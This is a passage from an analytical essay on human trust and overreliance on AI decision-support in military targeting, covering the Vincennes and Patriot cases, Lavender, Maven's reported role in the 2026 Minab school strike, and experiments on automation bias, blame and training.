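The US Navy's investigation of the Vincennes incident, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. One also reported a military transponder code, but the ship's recordings did not show the airliner sending one. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. The investigators thought stress and expectation had led people to distort what they saw without realising it.

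Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and both civilian and military aircraft use the kind of transponder code it received from the airliner. The investigation therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew had overruled it. The crew misread or misreported correct data rather than rejecting a judgment by the system, so the Vincennes is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than it first appears.

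| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system got right or wrong | Wrongly classified an aircraft as a missile | Correctly recorded a climbing aircraft |
| What people did | Accepted the classification | Reported a descent and a military code |
| Time to decide | About one minute | About three minutes and 40 seconds |
| Would waiting have helped? | Probably, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft | Only if someone had reread the data |

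Advice to trust the machine more would have been good for the Vincennes crew but bad for the Patriot crew. The Patriot crew needed time to get new data, while the Vincennes crew needed time to recheck the data they already had.

### Twenty seconds for Lavender

The best-known figure on hurried approval comes from a report on Israel's Lavender targeting system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an intelligence officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officer described handling dozens of targets a day and adding nothing but a stamp of approval.

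The Israeli military disputes this account. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The West Point researchers also doubted the reported 20 seconds. The accounts may differ because that was only one officer's part in a longer process, or because officers skipped examinations that the rules require.

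If the officer's account is accurate, the machine's speed doesn't explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, sixty targets take 20 minutes. Spending five minutes on each would take five hours, which fits into one shift. The officer may have had other work or thought that checking was pointless, or superiors may have wanted targets immediately. Slowing down the software would not have solved any of those problems.

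### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the 2026 war with Iran and present its speed as a success. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Israeli forces were also using Maven, according to five people familiar with the matter (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

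Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (about 42 an hour), ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. It also cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a version of the chatbot Grok contributed to the Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours (about 21 an hour).

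Checking each of the first 1,000 targets for five minutes would take 83 hours, which 11 people could do in an eight-hour shift. But a proper check of a building can take much longer, because somebody has to find recent images, ask who uses the place and estimate how many civilians are nearby. At five hours per target, the checks would take 625 people a full shift. A targeting cell of 20 can produce a list as fast as a cell of 2,000, but it can't do that much checking. Because buildings don't move, however, staff could do much of this work before a war.

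#### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early reports, such as Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026), put the toll at 175 or more. The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

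The mistake began with old data. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the school from a neighbouring military base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target when they reached Central Command, which ran the war. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing US media reports, said in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* that American analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but noted them in a system not connected to the main military database.

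Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, found that Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations. It also found that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

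Accounts of the warnings point to two different failures:

- Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets, according to US officials cited by 凤凰网. If so, they took its silence as evidence that the data were sound, which is automation bias of the omission kind. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.
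- The Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and officials bypassed repeated warnings for "expediency", according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In that case people ignored a machine that was right.

Both accounts could be true if some officials bypassed the alerts and others, later in the process, never saw them. The later officials would then have taken the absence of alerts to mean that the record had no problems. Haste is a direct cause only in the account of "expediency", and it was the planners' choice, because the school could not move. The database had also been wrong for at least ten years, so the delay in correcting it did as much harm as the software's speed.

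The evidence for a link to AI still comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Common Dreams reported that members of Congress had asked in March whether Maven was used to identify the school and whether a human had verified the target. Ansari's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on its use of AI in the strikes on Iran.

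Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This appears to be the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender into the record. The hearing is good evidence of critics' fears, but it could not establish what Central Command's staff did on 28 February.

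A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. At Minab, commanders could have met that requirement by checking the same outdated record.

### Results that come late or never

According to 凤凰网, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. Most users of decision-support systems wait much longer to learn whether the advice was good, and some never do. For example, an analyst who approves a strike on a suspected militant because of a risk score may never find out who was killed.

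Users may also learn the results of only some of their decisions. In the earlier 100-case example, the operator overrode 20 recommendations, of which 14 were right and 6 wrong. Suppose all 100 were recommendations to strike, and the operator learns what happened only when a strike goes ahead. Of the 80 strikes, 76 hit military targets, a success rate of 95%. Accepting every recommendation would have produced a rate of 90%.

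The operator judged eight fewer cases correctly than the system did, but overriding looks like an improvement in the record. The record omits the 14 military vehicles wrongly spared, so nobody could tell from the strikes alone whether overriding was worthwhile.

#### Blaming the wrong adviser

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied what people change when they see a bad result but not which decision caused it. The 26 participants, all video-game players, each commanded one side in a naval battle, with five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another how many to send to attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and each person played six that counted.

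The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, though the timing of the attack affected the score less, and many barely changed their defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players had blamed the wrong decisions and therefore the wrong adviser.

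The results show more clearly what players changed than whom they blamed. Parakh and Feigh asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers. Attacking later could also be a sensible precaution, since it keeps aircraft in reserve for defence.

The experiment can't show that delay caused the mistake either, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision. Players could also see both sides' scores during the game, so the delay was only partial. With two advisers and decisions that affect one another, people might blame the wrong adviser even if they saw results instantly.

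The design could also have misled players because the advisers were fully trained in the medium and hard games but poorly trained in the easy ones, where scores were generally higher. A player who judged the advisers by the final score could easily have preferred the poorly trained ones. Commanders can make the same mistake if one unit uses a system against a weak enemy and another uses a better system against a strong one.

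#### How many results are enough?

Even when results arrive promptly and are reported honestly, a unit needs time to collect enough of them to judge its system. Suppose it wants to know whether the system is right 90% or 80% of the time. After 20 results, a 90% system would have made two mistakes on average, but an 80% system would have made two or fewer about one time in five. After 100 results, the 90% system would have made ten mistakes on average, and the 80% system would have made ten or fewer less than one time in 100.

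If the unit receives two confirmed results a week, it needs almost a year to collect 100, and by then it may be using different software.

### What an update does to earned trust

*Developing AI Trust* contrasts AI with older military equipment, which testers could approve once because its reliability changed slowly. AI-enabled systems can improve or get worse quickly, and may do so in one setting but not another. The article concludes that testers have to keep reassessing the system and people's trust in it.

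An update can improve a system yet worsen its users' results. Suppose a crew uses image-recognition software to identify 800 vehicles in open desert and 200 in forest. The old version misidentifies 16 in the desert and 40 in the forest. The crew have learned to distrust it in forest, so they check every answer there and correct three-quarters of the mistakes.

The new version is wrong 4% of the time everywhere, with 32 mistakes in the desert and eight in the forest, and the crew keep their old habits.

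| | Mistakes by the software | Mistakes the crew correct | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 56 | 30 | 26 |
| New version | 40 | 6 | 34 |

The software makes 16 fewer mistakes, but eight more get past the crew, because more of them now occur where the crew doesn't check. The crew's experience was accurate for the previous version of the program, but not for this one. Bansal and colleagues showed the same effect in 2019, when they found that updating an AI adviser to be more accurate could reduce the performance of the human and AI together.

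After an update, how much a system's old record should count depends on what the developers changed. If a system was correct in 95 of the last 100 cases before the update and seven of the first ten after it, pooling all the cases gives an estimated accuracy of about 93%, while counting each old case as a tenth of a new one gives about 83%. Pooling is reasonable if the update only rearranged the menus. If it replaced the model, the new cases deserve more weight, though ten are too few for a reliable estimate.

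Users often don't know what kind of update they have received. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which recalled two million cars in December 2023 in response to a US safety investigation and sent them new software with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Drivers received a written summary, which they could ignore, and no training or test. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Soldiers could likewise keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse at something it used to do well.

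Distrust can become outdated in the same way. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. An officer who formed an opinion of Maven then may still distrust it for faults that later versions have corrected. The officer may also have moved to another unit and passed that opinion to people who never saw the tests.

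Freezing the software would let crews get to know it, but would also leave its faults in place. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. US government auditors found that a small timing error in the software had grown during more than 100 hours of continuous operation, until the system was looking for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Army already knew of the problem and had written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

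## Trust among commanders and political leaders

Leaders judge systems on much thinner evidence than operators do. A unit that receives two confirmed results a week can form a fair opinion of its system in about a year, but a head of government may not face two similar crises in a career. Leaders can also lose a command or an election over a mistake.

### How a leader's position differs

A system's advice usually reaches a leader through staff. For example, an analyst may see that a program gave a building a 62% chance of being an enemy headquarters, and that the newest image of it is four months old. A staff officer shortens this to "probable headquarters" on a slide, which the commander sees among thirty others. Nobody has lied, but the commander doesn't see the probability or the age of the image, the two facts that would have helped most in deciding whether to ask for a check.

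Leaders also have a harder time than operators judging a system's advice by its results. An operator may eventually learn whether a vehicle was a tank. But suppose a system advises a president to send warships through a blockade, the president waits instead, and the crisis ends after a month. Waiting may have been wise, or the warships might have ended the crisis in a week. Even if the president had followed the advice and it had led to disaster, that wouldn't prove the advice was bad, because the alternatives could have been worse.

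Leaders have some advantages that few operators share. They often have days to decide, they can ask advisers who disagree with one another, and they can order more tests or refuse to use a system at all.

### What senior officers said they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Lushenko surveyed the officers, most of them between 36 and 55 years old, in October 2023. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's earlier article on the experiment, *Trust but verify* (2024).

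The method was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented options that differ in several ways at once. Officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. A computer then chose nine features of the technology at random:

- whether it works on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, protection or gathering intelligence
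- its precision
- how much control people keep over it
- how many civilians die
- how many US soldiers it saves
- how much it contributes to the mission
- whether it is subject to international rules, US rules or none
- which other country has adopted it, such as China or France

Each officer rated nine of these scenarios from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko could estimate the effect of precision by comparing the average rating of scenarios with maximum precision to the average of those with moderate precision. Because the computer chose the features at random, the other eight should affect both averages roughly equally. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral.

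| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust (0 to 1) | The same change in points on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Human control | Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Oversight | International rules instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Purpose | Intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
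| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust far more than any other factor in the table. One officer would accept such deaths if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers", which is a stricter rule than many armies apply. Officers trusted technology that shared control with a person more than manually operated technology, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy lowered trust most when the technology was used to carry out strikes.

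Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under US rules, which is not a statistically significant difference, although Lushenko stresses international oversight. The officers seem to have cared that the technology was regulated, but not much about who regulated it. Which other country had adopted the technology also made no clear difference. That counts against the idea that an arms race would make officers trust AI more, although one officer worried that China might know how to defeat the technology because it had adopted it too.

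These officers' ratings were milder than the earlier article's description of them as sceptics who question the merits of working with AI. All but one of the averages that Lushenko reports are above the neutral point, including 0.59 for fully autonomous technology. The exception is 0.47, for technology that killed the most civilians.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. If those attitudes last, the next generation of commanders may accept AI more readily, which is not clearly desirable.

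#### Did the officers rate an adviser?

The 2026 paper presents the results as evidence about AI in "strategic-level decision-making", meaning leaders' choices about whether and how to fight. In 2024 Lushenko presented the same survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield. The earlier description fits the scenarios better, because officers rated a technology that soldiers use in a war, often to attack something, and never received advice from it. An officer might want a strike drone to be extremely precise but still accept a rough forecast of how an enemy government will react.

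Lushenko argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar factors at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Adding those scenarios would make the experiment a better test. For now, it is fairly good evidence of what these officers value in military technology but weak evidence of whom or what they would listen to in a crisis.

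The officers also knew the number of civilians killed and the contribution to the mission in each scenario before they gave a rating. An officer who marks down a system for killing hundreds of people is therefore partly judging its performance, whereas a leader has to decide before knowing the outcome.

Lushenko cites a British study as evidence that senior officers judge AI at different levels of war by much the same factors. But the study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), examined human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise people's abilities above normal. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about nine ethical principles, including international law, and transparency and accountability. Personnel may want accountability for both a performance-enhancing implant and a targeting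 program, but their views on augmentation can't show whether British commanders would trust a machine's advice. The researchers had also chosen the principles beforehand.

### Why stated trust may not predict use

One war-college officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", then added that AI would be a big part of the future. This officer might well use AI every day without fully trusting it. Conversely, a commander who rates a system highly in a classroom may hesitate to rely on it when a brigade is at risk.

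Lushenko accepts that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis. He also points out that senior officers may have to adopt AI because politicians and their superiors tell them to. In the West Point experiment, which scored actual decisions, trust ratings did not predict which cadets would follow wrong advice, and there is no obvious reason to expect colonels' ratings to be more predictive.

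Pressure from leaders to use AI is easy to find. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Pentagon poster, modelled on the Uncle Sam recruiting picture, that reads "I want YOU to use AI", and reports that the department's GenAI.mil service has reached 1.5 million users. Some of them presumably logged in because they were urged to, rather than because they trusted the service.

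### A crisis over Taiwan

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024) came closer to the situation of a leader receiving advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, invented a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and gathered experts on technology and the region to work through it. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences.

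The experts immediately asked how the assistant worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its suggestions with the opinions of the people around the table. Assessing this additional source of advice took time. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow down decisions in a crisis, although officials usually promote it as a way to speed them up.

This seems to be the simulated crisis that Hill and Blair cited as a warning about delay, although experts, not leaders, asked the questions. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an assistant could improve a decision by criticizing the group's preferred plan or raising options nobody had considered, even if the decision took longer.

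Having an AI in the meeting could discourage debate. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The former US secretary of state had such a reputation that an ordinary analyst might have kept quiet in his presence. If everyone in the room believes that the machine knows best, the group may adopt its view without much discussion. A leader would then hear several people agree without learning that they were all relying on the AI.

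#### Whose machine is it?

A leader also has to consider which department built the assistant. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the richest departments to build the best systems, which in Washington would favour the Department of Defense. A system that defence officials designed and trained on military data might suggest military responses more readily than one from the State Department. A president who knows this can treat its advice as the Pentagon's opinion. Otherwise, the president might mistake it for a neutral calculation and count it as independent support for the Pentagon's view.

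In one version of the crisis, American intelligence indicated that China had handed part of its decision-making to an AI, with no human involvement. The experts struggled to interpret China's moves, because an aggressive one might be a deliberate threat or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh fear that leaders would assume it was deliberate. Leaders could distrust their own system and still trust an enemy's too much, by assuming that it always does what its owners intend.

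#### What an exercise like this can show

An exercise can reveal questions and problems that its designers had not thought of, but it can't show how common they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh had no second group working through the same blockade without an assistant, so the claim that AI slows decisions is a reasonable inference from the discussion, not a measurement. The assistant was imaginary, so its advice had no track record. The participants also did not risk their careers by what they recommended.

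A stronger version would put many groups through the same crisis, give half of them a working assistant, and deliberately make some of its advice bad. The researchers could then compare how long groups took with and without the assistant, and measure how often those with it accepted the bad advice. The main obstacle is finding enough leaders. Even 20 groups of former ministers and generals would be hard to recruit, and an experiment of that size would detect only a very large effect. If 2 of the 10 groups without an assistant decided to attack, at least 8 of the 10 with one would have to attack for the difference to be statistically significant.

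### Blame for following and for overriding

Leaders answer for what happens, and a machine's recommendation changes what other people can hold against them. The problem arises in this way:

1. A system makes a recommendation, and somebody keeps a record of it.
2. The leader has to follow it or override it without knowing whether it is right.
3. If the leader follows it and it was wrong, critics can say that the leader let a machine decide.
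4. If the leader overrides it and it was right, critics can produce the record and say that the leader ignored a warning.
5. If the leader overrides it and it was wrong, the harm never happens, and there may be nothing to show that the leader prevented it.

| | The machine was right | The machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leader follows | Success, for which the machine may get the credit | Blame for surrendering judgement |
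| Leader overrides | Blame for ignoring a warning | Harm avoided, perhaps without anyone noticing |

Before computers, leaders already risked ignoring a human adviser who turned out to be right. But human advice is often vague, and advisers can change their account of it later. A decision-support system can store every recommendation with the exact time and a confidence score.

Fear of blame can keep a leader from making the least harmful decision. In the earlier example about vehicles on video, hitting a civilian vehicle was three times as bad as letting a military one go. If *p* is the chance that a recommendation to strike is right, striking does less harm on average only when *p* is greater than 3 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 75%. A leader who cares only about blame would make the same calculation but weight each error by the blame it would bring.

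| What the leader wants to minimise | Recommendation followed when its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Harm, if a wrongful strike is three times as bad as a missed target | 75% |
| Blame, if both mistakes attract the same amount | 50% |
| Blame, if overriding a correct machine attracts twice as much | 33% |
| Blame, if following a wrong machine attracts nine times as much | 90% |

A leader who expects equal blame for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one would follow a recommendation to strike that has a 60% chance of being right, although holding back would do less harm. A leader who expects nine times as much blame for following a wrong recommendation would refuse even if the chance were 85%. An observer could describe the first leader as too trusting and the second as too distrustful, though both might have judged the system's accuracy correctly.

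#### Who gets blamed in practice?

Evidence about how people divide this blame is limited. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg that presented participants with a scenario in which an enemy weapon accidentally killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. Chivvis and Kavanagh take this to mean that people forgive human error more readily than machine error.

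Participants in the experiment wanted to punish the country that had used the program, perhaps because they thought its leaders had been reckless to rely on such a weapon. If voters judge their own leaders the same way, they would blame a president more for following a machine's mistaken advice than for following a general's. This is a guess, because the experiment was about a foreign enemy.

When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on the human closest to it, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human absorbs the blame, which limits the damage to the system's reputation.

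In a headquarters, the person closest to the system is usually an operator. An analyst who has 45 seconds to approve each target is easy to blame, while the commander who set that pace can say that a human checked every strike. Leaders can also be crumple zones, as when Palantir's disclaimer about the data after the Minab strike left the military to answer for them. But unlike Elish's operator, a leader chose to use the system and decided how many people would check it, so more of the blame a leader receives may be deserved.

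Lushenko expects that leaders who adopt a machine's recommendations could be censured or dismissed if a war based on them fails. He also suggests that approval from Congress may help shield commanders when something goes wrong. Officers who favoured such approval rated the technology about 0.14 higher, but the result was statistically weak. It also can't show that approval creates trust, because he compared officers' opinions instead of varying approval at random. His suggestion about shielding commanders makes it less clear whether officers like oversight because they think regulated systems work better or because they want somebody else to share the blame.

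An article in War on the Rocks warns that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust for the Pentagon, it will spend its money on ensuring someone can be blamed rather than on winning wars. This is a fair criticism of rules that only produce signatures. But a commander who expects to answer for a system's mistakes has a strong reason to ask how well it works before using it. Without that accountability, the consequences of a bad system fall mainly on the people it harms.

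*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that people write "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons before they are used, so that moral and legal responsibility stays with those people. For decision support, a commander could write down when staff may act on a recommendation and what they must check first. After a disaster, investigators could then ask whether those instructions were reasonable given what the commander knew, which is fairer than judging the commander by the result. Such instructions would help little in a crisis that nobody had foreseen.

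Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence now has a senior officer who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers don't take over responsibility from the commanders who act on a system's advice. Balis and O'Neill expect command to become less personal, more like a flock of starlings moving together than a single kingfisher. If they are right, it will be harder to say who made a decision and more tempting to blame whoever pressed the last button.

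### Trusting the people who use the system

Most leaders never test a system themselves. They watch how other people treat it and adopt the same attitude, which researchers call trust by proxy. This is often sensible, because a general can't learn the false alarms of every program in a headquarters but can ask a sergeant who has used one for a year.

Leaders can misplace their trust when they credit the system with work that people did. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The staff remove 15 of the 20 wrong ones, along with 5 right ones by mistake. The leader sees the remaining 80, of which 75 are right, and concludes that the system is about 94% accurate, when it is actually 80% accurate. If the leader then moves the checkers to other jobs because the system seems to make so few mistakes, the leader will receive 20 wrong recommendations instead of 5.

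Trust by proxy can also be circular. A general tells the staff to use a new program, they use it because they were told to, and the general concludes from how much they use it that they must trust it. Lushenko similarly says that trust may be partly a performance, especially in armed forces, where leaders set the culture and subordinates adapt to it. A leader who has publicly praised a system will probably be the last to hear that it is failing.

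Leaders also influence one another. In May 2026, Seck's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* reported that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, had praised an AI tool that his forces used in combat. His word is likely to impress other generals more than test results would. But knowing that the tool saved an aircraft requires knowing that the aircraft would otherwise have been lost. Conley may have had good evidence of that from his crews, and another commander would need to ask for it before relying on his opinion.

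A leader can learn more from the people who use a system by asking when they last overrode it and what happened. Operators who can describe its usual mistakes give the leader useful information, but those who say only that it is excellent may have stopped checking it or may be saying what the leader wants to hear.

### Leaders in the US Air Force

American airmen have been getting mixed messages about AI. In May 2026 Vice President JD Vance warned graduating cadets not to "submit" to it (Stassis, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*, 2026). In July Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators in remarks that gave Stassis's *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026) its title. Both could be right about different tasks, but a junior officer who hears only the slogans learns how senior people feel about AI without learning when to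 use it.

By September the Air Force was planning to rely on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions matter most to leaders. A commander who allows an agent to act without asking has relied on it in advance, much like the captain of the fictional destroyer. But comfort is a doubtful aim, because an officer can be comfortable with a bad system.

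At an Air Force conference the same month, Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, explained why commanders might want to hand over more control when defending against swarms of drones (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). He argued that the officer in charge has seconds to act and is afraid of running out of interceptors, so has to trust a directed-energy weapon to stop the drones. Hiatt wants people to approve actions at first and later only to start the process. Epirus sells counter-drone weapons, so he has an interest in that trust. He called his case "physics fact", but physics can show only whether a beam will disable a drone, not whether the software has mistaken a friendly aircraft for one.

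Air Force officials disagree about what leaders should base their trust on. MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, told a conference that trust has to come from leadership, culture and risk management as well as technical transparency, because the most powerful systems are becoming harder to explain. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the service's command-and-control programmes, prefers to begin with narrow uses. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators in such cases have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can second-guess the machine.

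Cropsey's approach is safer where it applies, because people can still notice mistakes. An officer who knows roughly how long a tanker aircraft takes to reach a meeting point will question a schedule that allows half the time. Nobody has a similar feel for how a rival government will respond to a blockade, so for decisions of that kind leaders are closer to Chapa's position and have to rely on the people and institutions behind the advice.

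## Training, design and rules that bring reliance in line with reliability

If an AI system is unreliable, soldiers and commanders who trust it more will follow more of its bad advice. This is the objection to building trust in AI, which officials often talk about when they want soldiers and commanders to use it.

The operator in the 100-case example rejected 60% of the system's wrong recommendations and about 16% of its correct ones. Suppose a training course halves both rates. If the system is correct in 90 cases, the operator's score rises from 82 to 86. If enemy decoys have left the system correct in only 60, the score falls from about 75 to 67.

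Calibration is a better aim, because it means relying more on the system in the first situation and less in the second. But operators also need help telling which recommendations are wrong, because matching the system's overall error rate isn't enough. An operator who knows that the system errs in 10 cases out of 100, and so rejects 10 recommendations at random, will on average reject one wrong answer and nine right ones, and score 82 again.

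Good calibration sometimes means letting the machine work without intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than even elite pilots can.

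### Practising with a system that makes mistakes

People who have only seen a system succeed don't know what its failures look like. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. During training, the experimenters showed some of them wrong diagnoses and only warned the others that the software could be wrong. Those who had seen mistakes later checked more of the data behind each diagnosis, though still not always enough.

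General AI courses may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received chatbot advice with deliberate mistakes in three of six cases scored 73%, while those whose advice had no planted mistakes scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of bad advice, but it didn't eliminate it.

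The West Point experiment had no group of untrained cadets either, although Defense One credited training in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Michael Horowitz, a researcher on the earlier nine-country study, was more cautious. He told Defense One that such training "could be effective" and that cadets' training is probably not typical of the military.

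Trainers also have to decide how many mistakes to include. If a system errs once in 100 cases and trainees see 20, about four in five trainees will see no errors at all. Adding more errors would let everyone practise catching them, but could teach trainees that the system is worse than it is. That can happen quickly, as it did with the Australian cadets, many of whom gave up on the labels after one mistake. Trainers can reduce the problem by telling trainees the true error rate and concentrating the mistakes in conditions where the real system makes them, such as forest or snow.

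Distrust of one machine doesn't necessarily spread to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which pilots worked with several drones. An unreliable drone did not lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did add to their mental workload.

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users and keep them up to date. A pilot's licence is a reasonable model, but a qualification to use software would need to lapse whenever an update changed the situations in which the software makes errors.

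### Showing confidence and past results

Software can report its confidence in each recommendation, which helps users decide which ones to check first. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 flight instructors fly a simulator with software that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Some knew only the software's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those who saw the display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their actions when the software's confidence was low.

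Knowing when to doubt a system doesn't guarantee a better decision. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores made people more selective about following an AI but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. If people struggle with the same cases as the system, a low score can warn them that its answer is unreliable but can't help them find the right one. A low score is most useful when they can get other evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor.

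A chatbot's wording also conveys confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how often chatbots' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less.

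A confidence score has to be accurate. About nine in ten recommendations marked 90% should turn out right, and testers can check this on cases with known answers. A track record can also mislead by averaging over different conditions. The old image-recognition software in the earlier example was right about 94% of the time overall, but 98% in desert and 80% in forest, so a crew about to enter a forest needs the 80% figure.

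### Explanations

Explaining the AI's advice is the most popular remedy, but its record is mixed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to answer law-school admission questions or judge whether reviews were positive, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

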